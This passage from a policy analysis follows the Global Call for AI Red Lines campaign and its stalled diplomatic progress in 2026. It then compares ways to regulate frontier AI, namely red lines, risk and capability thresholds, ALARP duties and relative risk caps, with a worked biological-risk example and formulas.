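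The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned the idea into a public campaign. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which manage it, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By July 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai both signed.

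The organisers left specific red lines out of the call because people who agree that lines should exist may not agree on any particular one. They offer examples separately and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Critics complained that without specific lines, it was hard to tell the call from a general request for regulation.

The biological example shows why the wording matters. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". A model that triples a group's chance of success does that, so on a literal reading the developer could never release it, even with safeguards that stopped 99.9% of groups. If the ban covers only the help that gets past the safeguards, regulators have to decide how much help is too much and explain why a microbiology textbook doesn't count as facilitation.

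The World Economic Forum (2025) says a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and universal. The weapons example meets the second condition and probably the third, but it isn't clear. Regulators can make it clear by adding a test, which turns the red line into a capability threshold with a ban attached. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done something like this. According to Zhang and colleagues, its framework has a red line against lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and it prescribes two existing sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for measuring this.

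The campaign also cites OpenAI's Critical level for hacking as a red line that a company has already put into practice. When Astra met that level in September 2026, OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. It therefore treated the level as a capability threshold rather than a red line, which the campaign defines as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

Red lines work better for decisions that people make than for a model's abilities. China and the United States have agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither needed a risk estimate to do so, although each would find it hard to check the other's compliance. If governments ban systems that can copy themselves, somebody still has to decide how sure a regulator must be that a system can't, and the accepted chance of being wrong is a kind of risk threshold. Some supporters of red lines have suggested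 banning any system that an expert panel thinks has a non-trivial chance of killing everyone, which is also a risk threshold, though not a numeric one.

### Where the campaign stands

The organisers' plan was more modest than the call itself, because even if it had succeeded, treaty talks would only have started by the end of 2026. They hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and define clear ones at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. By December, the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

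Diplomats have moved more slowly. In July, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) repeated the warning the group gave after the India summit, that AI governance was "drifting into a void". IISD (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities at the Global Dialogue in Geneva that month. But according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants in a discussion of red lines that week were still calling for a shared understanding of what a red line is.

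In September, 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, and crossing one would lead to a meeting, not a ban. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). This was a serious gap because the US and China are home to most of the leading developers.

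On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments and better incident reporting at a meeting that France convened. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. On 21 November, UN talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example red lines, ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. A founder of the Future of Life Institute pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had already been talking for 14 years.

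Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027, after Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI red lines appears to exist.

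Supporters can still point to growing agreement. In Communications of the ACM, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes the call for red lines as representing "a very strong consensus". The organisers report that the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and hacking, came up independently at each of their six workshops. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and it is much easier to agree on a list of dangers than on where to draw each line.

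### An ALARP duty with no upper limit

A government could adopt the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable without the numeric ceiling that usually accompanies it. In the biological example, suppose stricter identity checks would raise the share of groups stopped from 80% to 90%. This would cut the added risk by 2 in 100,000 a year, which for an attack that kills 1,000 people would prevent 0.02 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the checks are worth $200,000 a year. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds three times the benefit, the developer has to add the checks if they cost up to $600,000 a year. If they cost $5 million, it may release the model without them, even though the added risk is four times the threshold.

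If the attack would kill a million people, the same checks are worth $200 million a year, and the developer has to adopt them. The duty therefore depends heavily on how large a disaster analysts assume. It also never requires a developer to stop. A developer whose model posed an enormous risk would comply if no safeguard were affordable, which is a good reason to keep a ceiling on catastrophic risks.

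The duty gets stricter automatically as safeguards become cheaper, so it goes out of date less quickly than a list of required measures. An inspector can also ask why a developer lacks a safeguard that its competitors use, without estimating any probability.

### A cap on the increase in risk

The risk threshold in the example limits marginal risk as an absolute probability. A government could instead cap the increase in risk as a percentage of the baseline. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar approach without numbers, based on "minimal" and "substantial" increases over a suitable base case.

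Suppose the cap is 10%. Two of the ten groups triple their chances, so the average group's chance rises by 40% and the model fails. It would pass if safeguards stopped 95% of groups from getting its help. The result doesn't depend on how many groups there are or how likely they are to succeed without AI, because both figures cancel out. Regulators need to know only how much the model helps and what share of groups it helps, and they can at least partly measure both.

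The harm that a relative limit permits depends on its baseline. Ten percent of the invented baseline is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the true yearly risk without AI were 1%, as the 2017 estimate that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite suggests, 10% of it would be 1 in 1,000. If the baseline included a rival's equally helpful model that had no safeguards, the limit could even let the developer remove all of its own.

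| Rule | Can an outsider check it? | Harm or proxy? | How fast does it date? | Who makes the value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric risk threshold | Only the method behind the estimate | Harm | Slowly, though estimates date fast | Whoever sets the number |
| State capability threshold | Yes, by repeating the test | Proxy | Fast | The agency, often without stating it |
| Red line | Only if the wording is precise | Proxy, for abilities | Slowly, though its tests date fast | The states that agree to it |
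| ALARP duty alone | Partly, by comparing safeguards | Harm, weighed against cost | Slowly | Regulators and courts |
| Percentage cap on added risk | Partly, but not the baseline | Harm, in relative terms | As fast as the baseline changes | Whoever sets the percentage and baseline |

### The probability inside a capability threshold

Critics object that capability thresholds hide a judgement about risk, a problem that Raman and colleagues also note. In the example, the state's 90% standard allows an added risk of 2 in 100,000 a year if there are ten groups, and 10 in 100,000 if there are 50. Nobody chose either figure, and voters can't object to a level of risk they haven't been told about.

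Defenders reply that a hidden but checkable rule is better than an explicit one nobody can check. A developer and a regulator who disagree about whether volunteers did 15 points better can run the trial again, but no experiment will settle whether the risk is 1 or 4 in 100,000. Raman and colleagues themselves call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

The reply is convincing about which rule should decide a particular release, but it doesn't justify keeping the probability hidden. An agency can publish the risk it thinks its threshold allows without making developers prove anything about that figure. Checkable rules also have limits. To be 95% confident that safeguards stop at least 90% of attackers, a tester needs about 30 mock attacks that all fail, and a developer could tune its safeguards to the kinds of attack it expects in the test.

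### A risk threshold that guides binding capability thresholds

A mixed scheme uses both kinds of rule. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use a risk threshold to help set their capability thresholds, and a government could do the same for a whole industry:

1. Ministers or legislators choose the risk threshold and publish it.
2. An agency builds a risk model for each danger, with one set of assumptions about attackers for every developer.
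3. The agency works out which combinations of capability and safeguards keep the risk under the threshold.
4. Those combinations become binding. A developer has to pass the tests, but doesn't have to prove a probability.
5. The agency repeats the calculation on fixed dates, and sooner if an incident contradicts its assumptions.

In the biological example, the third step is a short formula. The share of groups that may get past the safeguards is

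s = L / (G × u)

where L is the risk threshold, G is the number of groups a year, and u is the extra chance of success that the model gives each group it helps. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and ten groups, the requirements are:

| Extra chance per group helped | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 2 in 100,000 (the invented model) | 95% |
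| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The developer now needs 95% instead of the 90% that officials picked without a risk model. The requirement in the last row is almost a red line, because a tester would need about 3,000 mock attacks without a success to confirm that a model meets it. An agency could ban such models until someone finds a better way to test them. If intelligence services reported 20 groups instead of ten, the requirement for the invented model would rise to 97.5%, and the public could see why.

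The weakest part of the scheme is converting test results to u. Volunteers who complete 45% of laboratory tasks instead of 20% may not have tripled their chance of carrying out a real attack, and no experiment can show whether they have. Jackson and colleagues add that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is. An agency would probably have to start with a cautious value for u and revise it as evidence improved.

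The agency would also need the legal power to test unreleased models and to change the thresholds without a new law each time. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses to it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) treats incident monitoring as the source of evidence for refining and enforcing red lines, and the agency could use incident reports to refine and enforce its thresholds in the same way. If police found that a novice had got much further with a model's help than the risk model predicted, the agency would have a reason to raise u.

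Because the formula covers one model at a time, the agency would also have to lower L as more models came into use.

The scheme suits biological weapons and hacking better than loss of control, which is much harder to model. A government could still ban unsupervised self-replication, or set a capability threshold well below the level that worries experts. It would choose either limit by judgement rather than calculation, and should say so when it publishes the limit.
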